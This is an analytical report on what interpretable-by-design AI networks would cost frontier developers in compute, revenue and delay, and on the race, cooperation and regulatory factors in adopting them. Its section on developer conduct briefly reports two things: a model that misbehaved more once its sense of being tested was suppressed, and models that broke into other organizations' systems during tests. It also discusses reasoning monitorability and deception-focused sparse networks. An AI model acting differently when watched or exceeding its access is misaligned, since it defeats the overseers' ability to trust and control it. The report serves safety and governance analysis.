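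The opposing view is that networks are hard to interpret because they have too few units to represent each concept separately. Guide Labs' results fit this view, since its larger networks kept their concepts more separate. Gao and colleagues' networks have thousands of units per layer, whereas sparse autoencoders often have millions of features, and they think much wider networks might resolve the remaining superposition. They add that a little superposition may be useful to a network, in which case extra width would not remove it.

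Extra capacity can make a network's parts cleaner, but it does not reduce the number of parts a decision depends on. If an answer depends on 10,000 facts, a complete explanation has to include all 10,000, however neatly the network stores them. Steerling-8B limits an explanation to 160 concepts per token, but an answer of 2,000 tokens could still involve 320,000 separate contributions, and these describe only the final step. Evidence that larger networks have cleaner parts is therefore weak evidence that people could understand everything those networks do.

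Gao and colleagues suggest a less ambitious approach, in which a developer trains a sparse network on only a narrow but important range of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, and links it to an ordinary model through "bridges", which are learned maps between the two networks' internal states. Researchers could then study the sparse network and test their conclusions on the ordinary one, which would keep its capability. In a first trial, Gao and colleagues changed the unit in a sparse network that records the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second trial, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both trials used a model with only four layers.

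## What the penalty would cost a frontier developer in money and time

A developer facing a compute multiplier can buy the extra compute and match its dense baseline immediately, or it can train on an ordinary budget and sell a weaker model until it catches up. Company accounts show developers' total spending on compute, but outsiders usually have to estimate the cost of a single training run.

### Training

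Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's final training run, the one that produced the released model, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. An Nvidia H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would take about 350 million processor-hours and cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. The 40 percent and the $2 are round assumptions, and a newer run might be several times larger.

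On these figures, a multiplier of 2 adds $700 million to a run and a multiplier of 100 adds $69 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that rate, a run with a multiplier of 100 would take all of Anthropic's compute spending for about 21 months. A multiplier of 1000 would bring the run to $700 billion, nearly four-fifths of the $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic has disclosed, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Some of those contracts run into the 2030s.

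Most of the compute a developer spends on R&D goes to work other than the final training run, such as experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. A developer could run many experiments on constrained networks with the same compute as before if it accepted weaker networks. But some experiments, such as those on reinforcement learning for reasoning, need a model that is already capable, and training a constrained network to that level takes more compute.

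If every experiment needed the full multiplier, the cost would be far higher. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A multiplier of 2 would therefore cost the company between $700 million per final run, if only those runs needed it, and about $6 billion every six months, if all of this work did.

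### Serving customers

How much the constraint adds to the cost of serving (running the finished model for users) depends on how the developer makes up the lost performance. If the developer increases network size and training text by about the same factor, a training multiplier of $m$ makes the network about $\sqrt{m}$ times larger, so each token takes about $\sqrt{m}$ times as much compute. In OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, the full multiplier applies to serving as well as training.

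The table starts from the $700 million run and the $2.38 billion Anthropic spent serving customers in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware took the second figure from the company's filing for its public share sale.

| Compute multiplier | Added to one final run | Added to six months of serving, at $\sqrt{m}$ per token | Added to six months of serving, at $m$ per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.14 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
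| 2 | $0.7 billion | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 10 | $6.3 billion | $5.1 billion | $21 billion |
| 100 | $69 billion | $21 billion | $236 billion |
| 1000 | $700 billion | $73 billion | $2.4 trillion |

A developer pays for the final training run once, but serving costs grow with sales and continue as long as customers use the model. If the full multiplier applies to both, the added cost of serving overtakes the added cost of the run in less than two months.

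Anthropic's revenue in those six months was $16.29 billion, or 6.8 times its serving cost. A constraint that made serving seven times as expensive would therefore have left nothing for research, marketing or staff. A year earlier, in the first half of 2025, the company spent $1.02 billion on serving and earned $1.16 billion, so a 14 percent increase in serving cost would have used up all of its revenue.

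OpenAI may have had less room to absorb higher serving costs than Anthropic has now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute and earned $6 billion between August and December 2025. On those figures, a 50% increase in serving costs would have used up all its revenue. The estimates come from public reports, not company accounts.

Training a smaller network on more text would move some of this expense back to training. This works for constraints that leave the arithmetic per token roughly unchanged, such as bilinear layers, but helps much less with weight-sparse networks. Guide Labs' concept module adds only 3.4 percent to the training compute per token in Steerling-8B. If it added the same share to serving, Anthropic's six-month serving cost would have risen by about $80 million, not counting any effect on what the network learns.

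### When chips are scarcer than money

These amounts assume that the developer can buy as much compute as it wants. In its filing, Anthropic describes itself as "compute-constrained", meaning that customers want more than it can supply. It faces this shortage despite having had larger cash reserves at the end of June 2026 than all but two non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest data-center owners are spending a record of nearly $700 billion a year and still can't get enough compute to meet demand.

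A developer without spare chips would have to meet a constraint's extra compute needs by giving up other uses of its chips. If a constraint had doubled the compute per token in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have paid another $2.4 billion for serving, assuming it could get unlimited chips. With a fixed number of chips and unchanged prices, it could have served only half as much and would have lost about $8.1 billion in revenue. A 20 percent increase in compute per token would have added $0.5 billion in compute costs with unlimited chips, or lost it $2.7 billion in revenue with a fixed number. Anthropic could have avoided the lost revenue by moving chips from research to serving, but a doubling would have taken about 40 percent of the compute it used for training, research and internal work.

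Developers can sometimes rent extra capacity at short notice, but it usually costs more per unit, according to Tom's Hardware. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that such purchases took Anthropic from a $974 million operating profit in one quarter to a $567 million loss in the next. Building permanent capacity is slower. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so doubling that would cost roughly $72 billion.

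Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, the company would need six months of growth to offset a constraint that doubled its need for compute, and 20 months to offset one that multiplied it by ten.

### How many months behind

A developer that keeps to an ordinary budget falls behind by an amount that depends on how fast the field is moving. Effective compute is the amount of training compute adjusted for improvements in method, so that a technique that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles the effective compute. If it grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a constrained network with multiplier $m$ reaches today's dense frontier once growth has made up the multiplier, when $g^{t/12} = m$. Solving for $t$ gives

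$$\text{months} = 12\,\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}.$$

Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Multiplying the two rates gives a $g$ of about 15. The paper's 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so $g$ could be from 9 to 26 even if the estimate of compute growth is exactly right. The first column below leaves out algorithmic progress.

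| Compute multiplier | $g = 5$ | $g = 9$ | $g = 15$ | $g = 26$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 months | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 34 | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| 1000 | 52 | 38 | 31 | 25 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the multiplier, so a multiplier of 1000 causes a delay only about ten times as long as a multiplier of 2 does. Faster progress shortens the delay in months, but the constrained network is still behind by the same factor in effective compute.

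With $g$ at 15, the multiplier of about 1.06 for bilinear layers would put a developer eight days behind. The multiplier of roughly four for the Mixture of Wide Experts would mean a delay of six months, and the multiplier of 100 to 1000 for OpenAI's sparse networks would mean 20 to 31 months. These multipliers all come from small networks, and the delays assume that they stay the same at the frontier.

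For small multipliers, the developer could train for longer. If a run normally takes three months, a multiplier of 1.2 adds 18 days on the same chips, slightly less than the delay in the table. At a multiplier of 2, training for longer and waiting for progress both add about three months. Above that, waiting is faster. At a multiplier of 10, for example, the run would take two and a half years.

The formula also holds only if new methods help constrained networks as much as dense ones. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year for dense networks but only twofold for constrained ones, perhaps because some new techniques conflict with the constraint. The multiplier would then grow by 50% each year. A multiplier that started at 2 would reach 6.75 after three years, and the delay would grow from 3 months to more than 8.

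In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models. With $g$ at 15, a multiplier of about 2.5 would put a frontier developer equally far behind. A developer with a larger multiplier would be charging for a model weaker than one its customers could download, although it might still offer better service or a more readable model. The threshold is uncertain, since it falls to 1.7 if $g$ is 5 and rises to 3 if $g$ is 26.

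The revenue lost during a delay could easily exceed the cost of the compute. Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI, and Rijo gives $17.0 billion for the third. If a three-month lag in capability had also set revenue back three months, the company would have earned $5.4 billion less in the third quarter, nearly eight times the assumed cost of a final run. The true loss might be smaller, because a chip shortage was already limiting sales, or larger if customers moved to a competitor.

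### A readable model for study

A developer could avoid nearly all of these losses by selling an ordinary model and building a readable one only for research. Customers would never use the readable model, so it would not raise serving costs or delay releases. Gao and colleagues propose a series of sparse networks, the largest about as capable as GPT-3. Studying them would help researchers understand a frontier model if the same kinds of circuit appear in sparse and dense networks of all sizes.

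GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, at six FLOPs per parameter per token. Multiplying that by 100 to 1000 gives 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 6 to 60 percent of the compute estimated for Grok 4. At the prices assumed above, the study model would cost between $42 million and $420 million.

Even the upper figure is affordable for a large developer. It is about 5 percent of the roughly $9 billion that Epoch AI projected OpenAI would spend on research and development compute in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of that year, which together could do the work in about five days. The cost might also be lower, because a dense network trained with today's methods needs less compute than GPT-3 did to reach the same capability, and the multiplier applies to that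 smaller amount.

The harder problem is keeping such a network readable. If the extra compute came entirely from making the network larger, with one weight in 1,000 nonzero, it would have 17.5 to 175 trillion weights, 17.5 to 175 billion of them nonzero. That is hundreds or thousands of times more than the tens of millions at which Gao and colleagues already had trouble. Storing 175 trillion weights as 16-bit numbers would also fill the memory of about 4,400 H100s, before counting anything else training needs.

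People would then have to study the result. At Gao and colleagues' rate of about a day for each simple circuit, 10,000 circuits would take one person about 40 years.

### Bridges to an ordinary model

A study model is useful only if what researchers learn from it applies to the model customers use. Gao and colleagues try to build that link during training, using what they call bridges. They start with a finished dense model and train a sparse network with the same number of layers alongside it. A bridge before each attention block and each layer of neurons translates between the two networks' internal states. Its encoder $E_i$ turns the dense state $x_i$ into a sparse one by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest outputs. Its decoder $D_i$, which is linear, turns the sparse state $z_i$ back into a dense one.

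Training adds three losses to the sparse network's usual prediction loss. The first makes the translations accurate:

$$\sum_i \text{NMSE}\big(E_i(x_i),\, z_i\big) + \text{NMSE}\big(D_i(z_i),\, x_i\big),$$

where NMSE is the average squared error relative to the size of the target. The other two use mixtures of the networks. In one, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, the bridge translates its state, and the sparse network finishes the calculation. In the other, the sparse network starts and the dense model finishes. Both losses penalize any difference between the mixture's predictions and those of the dense model alone. This pushes the sparse network to do similar work at each stage, since a network that only gave the same final answers would fail when it took over halfway.

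Each of $L$ layers can be sparse or dense, which gives $2^L$ combinations, but the losses cover only those that switch once between the two. A model with 100 layers has 200 places to switch, and testing the dense-to-sparse switch at all of them for every piece of text would take about as much arithmetic as 100 extra passes through the sparse network. A developer would presumably test only a few switches at a time.

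In both of their trials, the researchers changed one channel of the sparse network and carried the change across the bridge. If $z_j$ is the channel's value on the actual text and $z_j'$ is its value on a contrasting text, the dense state changes by

$$\Delta x = s\,(z_j' - z_j)\,w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the bridge's vector for that channel and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In the trial with quotation marks, $z_j$ came from a double-quoted string and $z_j'$ from a single-quoted one. In the trial with colons, which had the weaker effect, the researchers chose a channel that is strongly negative on lines starting with `if`, `while` or `except`. They gave the dense model a line ending in `return True` and moved the channel toward its value for `while True`, which made a colon more likely.

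Both results show that a readable channel in the sparse network corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model reaches its answer through the same steps. A probe might find a similar direction with far less compute, so the case for bridges depends on whether whole circuits carry over to the dense model, which neither trial tested. The researchers also picked each channel by hand.

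A bridge removes the penalty from the product, but the developer still has to train the sparse network. If that network had to reproduce everything a frontier model does, it would take 100 to 1000 times the frontier model's compute, which would cost $70 billion to $700 billion at the prices assumed above. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way. OpenAI still lists extracting sparse circuits from dense models as one of two ways around the inefficiency. The other is finding more efficient ways to train interpretable networks.

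### A sparse model for one kind of behaviour

The developer could reduce the cost further by training the bridged sparse network only on text involving one kind of behaviour, such as deception. Gao and colleagues think the result could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Nobody has published a cost for such a network, but a simple calculation shows when it would be affordable. Suppose the sparse network needs one percent of the frontier model's training text, and a dense network one percent of the frontier model's size would be capable enough for the task. With a multiplier of 1000, training the sparse network would take a tenth of the frontier run's compute, or about $70 million. If the task needed a dense network a tenth of the frontier model's size, training the sparse network would take as much compute as the frontier run.

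Deception may well be a task of the second kind. Closing a quotation mark takes little knowledge of the world, but deceiving someone may require information about what that person believes, what they are likely to check and which false statement they would accept. A small sparse network might learn to detect crude lies but miss those that depend on information it lacks. It would also explain the dense model only on text like its own training text, while a developer worried about deception needs to know what the dense model does in situations nobody thought to include.

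## Whether a developer would accept the penalty voluntarily

A developer that can build a readable network still needs a reason to accept the performance penalty. Safety researchers call this kind of penalty an alignment tax, meaning the extra resources or lost performance involved in building an AI system that reliably does what people intend, rather than one that doesn't. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* says the tax can include developer time, compute and lost performance as well as money. The EA Forum credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses, which are getting developers to accept the tax, by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and reducing it. Better hardware and more efficient designs would reduce the tax, but someone would still have to bear whatever remained.

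### Kinds of alignment tax

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, separates performance taxes (the aligned model does worse at some task), development taxes (aligning it takes staff and compute) and time-to-deployment taxes (aligning it delays the release). An interpretability constraint can impose any of these, depending on whether the developer sells a weaker model, buys extra compute or trains for longer. Building a library of concepts is always a development tax.

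Leike suggests measuring a performance tax by the extra compute a finished model needs to recover its lost performance. If the model has to write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100 percent. The measure works well for changes made after pretraining but less well for interpretability constraints, because a network that never learned a fact cannot supply it by generating more answers.

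Alignment training has also been easier to justify. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, added 5 to 20 percent to GPT-3's development cost, and that most of this would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A compute multiplier, by contrast, applies to the whole of every training run. InstructGPT was also a better product. In tests on users' prompts, people preferred its 1.3-billion-parameter version to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Nobody has shown a comparable commercial benefit from an interpretability constraint.

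Without such a benefit, Leike thinks that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to a competitor's model. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He notes that the products also differed in other ways.

### When adoption pays

A developer that cares only about profit will adopt a constraint if

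$$D + \Delta p\,\lambda H \;>\; \Delta R + \Delta K + \Delta W.$$

On the left, $D$ is the value of everyday gains, such as faster debugging or sales to customers who want explanations. $H$ is the damage from a serious failure, $\lambda$ is the share of that damage the developer would bear, and $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the probability of the failure. $\Delta p$ includes only the reduction beyond what post-hoc methods on a dense model would achieve, because the developer could use those anyway. The right side includes lost revenue, added costs, and future profit lost through a weaker market position.

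The table illustrates the inequality with two multipliers, 1.06 and 10. The first is the figure for bilinear layers, and the second is within the range that Mack and colleagues estimated for their ParityTransformer. The assumptions are a $700 million final training run every six months, Anthropic's serving costs from the first half of 2026, and compute per token that rises as the square root of the multiplier.

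| | Multiplier of 1.06 | Multiplier of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Added to one final run | $0.04 billion | $6.3 billion |
| Added to six months of serving | $0.07 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Total | $0.11 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Delay if the developer buys no extra compute | 8 days | 10 months |

Suppose a serious failure would do $100 billion of damage and the developer would bear a tenth of it. If the developer buys the extra compute and there are no everyday gains, the small penalty is worth paying when the constraint lowers the probability of failure by at least 1.1 percentage points over the six months. If chips are scarce and the developer has to turn customers away, the threshold rises to about 5 points. The large penalty is never worth paying, because it costs more than the developer's entire share of the damage. A reduction of about 11 points would justify it if the developer bore all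 the damage, so a constraint can benefit society and still lose the developer money.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the general point that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds a similarly weak incentive to prevent minor failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. In Tsoy's model, the agency bears the loss, and the company that supplies the language model gains from extra safety only through the fees it can negotiate. The supplier may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits.

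### The race argument

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, show how competition can lead developers to give up safety even when a disaster would hurt them too. In their model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI then works safely with probability $s$ and causes a disaster otherwise.

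A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ measures enmity between the teams. Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won with probability $1/n$ anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

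$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

or at full safety if $\mu$ is at least $en$. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger $\mu$ increases it, because cutting corners then matters less compared with differences in skill. The table applies the model's formulas to the case $\mu = 2$.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk, no capabilities known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities known |
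|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Suppose three rival teams' capabilities are spread over six months of progress and a readable design is the only safety measure. Then $\mu$ is six months divided by the delay the design causes. With an enmity of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, all three teams would adopt the design in full if it delayed them by two months or less. A two-month delay corresponds to a compute multiplier of about 1.6. With a multiplier of 10, the teams would choose only about a fifth of full safety.

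These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that a team gains nothing from coming second except whatever satisfaction it takes in a rival's success. Another is that every team knows exactly how much safety its precautions provide, whereas developers are far from knowing this about interpretability. Each team is also assumed to choose its precautions only once, so it can't promise to be careful for as long as the others are.

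### What later models add

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives two reasons labs race. A lab that speeds up is more likely to win a commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it adds, because a catastrophe would destroy every lab's business. In the paper's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to reach an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe on the way. If they followed a common rule that maximized their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6 percent. The inputs and results are illustrative, not forecasts.

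The model can also include the competitive position a lab loses through delay, with each month reducing its odds against a rival by about 7 percent. If a lab fell ten months behind two equal rivals, its chance of winning the prize would drop from 33 to 19 percent. Assuming the delay itself didn't improve safety, the lab would break even only if its readable model removed about 57 percent of the danger from its own development, measured as cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time). If all three labs accepted the same delay, removing about 2 percent would be enough. A lab acting alone would need to remove only about 1.5 percent if the delay were eight days.

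The contrast comes partly from the model's assumptions. Gan assumed how fast labs race, then set the importance of arriving early to produce that speed. The direction of the result is more reliable than the numbers, because any reward for arriving ahead of rivals gives a lab more to lose by slowing down alone.

Better safety tools can also encourage labs to go faster. Gan modeled a 25 percent increase in the productivity of safety research. At an unchanged pace, this lowered the risk from 75 to 63 percent, but the labs moved more compute into capability research, and the risk ended at 66 percent. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether a cheap alignment breakthrough would make systems safer, and *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in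 *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a related model to study how the price of compute affects how much competitors spend on safety.

Profit-seeking firms do not always race, however. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. Disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability gets ahead of a safety threshold that advances at a speed $g$, where the firms' own top speed is 1. A firm's profits grow at a rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at a rate $\beta$ with its rival's. Let $h$ be the constant disaster rate that would make racing as unattractive as the actual risk does. In the main version of the model, the result depends on $h$:

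- If $h$ is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the firms race.
- If $h$ is between $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ and $(1-g)\alpha$, they may settle into either racing or mutual restraint.
- If $h$ is above $(1-g)\alpha$, restraint is stable and unconditional racing is not.

A developer's willingness to accept a penalty would then depend heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own work is and, in the middle range, on what it expects its rival to do.

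The two models reach different conclusions about whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find ignorance safest, because a team that sees a close rival has more reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions differ because only Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to one another. Real developers can do so, which favours the second view for a design that rivals could inspect. A constraint inside a secret network would do little to reassure them.

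In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and they also reacted to their opponent's previous choice. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations that the players lacked, so the result is better evidence that being behind can encourage unsafe choices than it is a guide to how any company would behave.

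### When firms cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that competition can push safety down but treat the result as a problem that companies can sometimes solve. Let $p$ be the probability that a developer's rival adopts a safety measure. The developer should adopt it too if

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d,$$

where $a$ is its payoff if both adopt, $b$ if it adopts alone, $c$ if only the rival adopts and $d$ if neither does. Trust raises $p$. Cooperation also becomes more likely when $a$ or $b$ rises and when $c$ or $d$ falls.

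The larger the penalty, the more confident a developer must be that its rival will also adopt. Suppose each developer gets 10 if both adopt and 6 if neither does. If only one adopts, it gets $6 - t$ and its rival gets $8 + t$, where $t$ is the advantage that shifts from the adopter to its rival. The inequality then reduces to $p > t/2$. With a small penalty, such as $t = 0.2$, a developer needs to be just over 10 percent confident that its rival will adopt. At $t = 1$ it needs to be more than 50 percent confident, and from $t = 2$ even certainty is not enough.

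Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, also question whether being first is worth so much. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and in many markets they have done better. Competition between AI developers may have no end point, in which case they meet repeatedly and can reward or punish each other's behaviour. People who run and work for companies also often care about more than profit. The researchers do not predict that developers will cooperate. Their example of successful self-regulation is the US nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which has the backing of a government regulator.

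The record of voluntary safety measures in AI is short. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term.

### What readability has been shown to prevent

The case for accepting the penalty depends on $\Delta p$, and there is almost no evidence about its size. No published study appears to show that an interpretable-by-design model prevented a harm that post-hoc methods applied to a dense model would have missed.

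The bracket circuit in OpenAI's sparse network is the closest an interpretable network has come to helping someone catch a dangerous behaviour. It revealed a weakness on long lists that dense networks share, but the failure was harmless, and anyone who tested long lists would have found it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's explanations of individual weights have not yet helped anyone catch a dangerous behaviour either.

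Direct comparisons with cheaper methods are less encouraging. The Mixture of Wide Experts was only slightly more readable than a dense network with a sparse autoencoder, and steering Steerling-8B worked no better overall than prompting it. Small circuits also may not reflect what the full network does.

Developers already use post-hoc methods to examine frontier models. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often, so ordinary testing would have given too favourable a picture. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also includes interpretability work in its safety assessment. A constrained design therefore justifies its performance penalty only if it reveals something these methods miss.

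A post-hoc method that finds nothing wrong may have overlooked the relevant part of the network, and its users may never learn what they missed. If such failures are common and serious, $\Delta p$ could be large. At present, a developer would be accepting a known penalty for a benefit that nobody has measured.

### What developers have done

OpenAI's treatment of readable reasoning comes closest to testing whether a developer would accept such a penalty. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another model can check that text for signs of misbehaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI said it might accept a "monitorability tax" to keep the reasoning readable, for example by running a smaller model that reasons for longer. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra while reporting reduced monitorability.

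This is evidence against the idea that a developer will hold back a more capable model because it is harder to read. It does not show how large a performance penalty OpenAI refused to accept, because outsiders do not know how much performance the company would have lost by restoring monitorability. The company may also have judged that its other safeguards were enough. Readable reasoning is a property of the text a model writes, and it can change during training without anyone choosing a different architecture.

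Anthropic's record fits the race models more closely. In February 2026, it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity towards the others, so a team with no lead takes no precautions.

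Yet in August, OpenAI said it had stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both paused after their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Developers will therefore accept some delay when a danger is concrete and the pause gives them time to fix it.

A permanent architectural constraint is a harder decision than a pause. Even if OpenAI's pause had stopped all progress for two weeks, it would have caused only as much delay as a compute multiplier of about 1.1. Unlike a pause, a multiplier also raises the cost of serving customers for as long as the model is on sale. The company can end a pause once it has fixed the problem, but it has to choose an architecture before training, when it may not know what the problem will be.

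Later events suggest that developers would prefer to act together. Fudenberg and Koh report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, and that the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. The cooperation argument predicts this for firms that fear both the risk and each other. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Developers can also apply controls and audits to ordinary dense models, so signing the accord is weak evidence that they would accept a less capable architecture.

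### Where a large tax might be acceptable

A developer may be much more willing to pay for a readable model that it does not sell. Leike makes this argument about AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would normally take 1 percent of a new model's development cost, a tax of 1,000 percent would raise it to 11 percent of the original development cost. He thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be tolerable because such a system has no competitors.

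The same reasoning supports building a sparse network only for study, as Gao and colleagues propose. But if the readable model takes a year to build, research on it may come too late for the frontier model it was meant to explain.

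## How regulation, liability and customers could change the decision

Governments, courts and customers can change what a developer gains or loses by choosing a readable network. The EU AI Act and the frontier-model laws of California and New York require developers to document, test or report on their models, and the EU also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. None of these laws prescribes an architecture, so a developer can comply with all of them while selling an ordinary dense network.

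### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of the architecture and the reasons for the main design choices. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to run adversarial tests, reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. Neither article restricts the choice of architecture.

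*Article 13* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output. But it requires only an "appropriate type and degree of transparency", and much of it concerns the instructions for use. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques among the practices that help with compliance, and these can be post-hoc. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025) still treats the article's practical meaning as an open question.

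The strongest wording is in the Act's preamble. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, developers should design high-risk systems so that the organizations using them can understand how they work. A recital can guide how a court reads the law, but it creates no duty by itself. The binding duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

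Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them. The organization that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could probably comply by stating the score, the main facts behind it and how its staff used it, without tracing the calculation through the network.

California's frontier law, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. Because the thresholds are based on training compute, they put interpretable networks that need more compute to reach the same capability at a slight disadvantage. The sparse study model that Gao and colleagues propose, about as capable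 as GPT-3, would take 3 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If a developer released it, it would exceed the EU threshold and might exceed the American ones, although the dense GPT-3 is far below all of them.

Federal policy in the United States relies on testing and voluntary controls. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four layers of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed that September, as internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Basu's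 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) includes self-policing among the accord's terms.

### How each lever enters the calculation

Regulation, liability and customers each change at least one term in the inequality that determines when a constraint is worth its cost. The table uses the same assumptions as before: a $700 million training run every six months, Anthropic's revenue and serving costs from the first half of 2026, and a serious failure that would cause $100 billion in damage. The last two columns show by how many percentage points the constraint would have to reduce the probability of that failure over six months to justify the added cost.

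| Compute multiplier | Added cost over six months | Price rise that would cover it | Reduction needed if the developer bears 10% of the damage | If it bears 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.37 billion | 2% | 3.7 points | 0.7 points |
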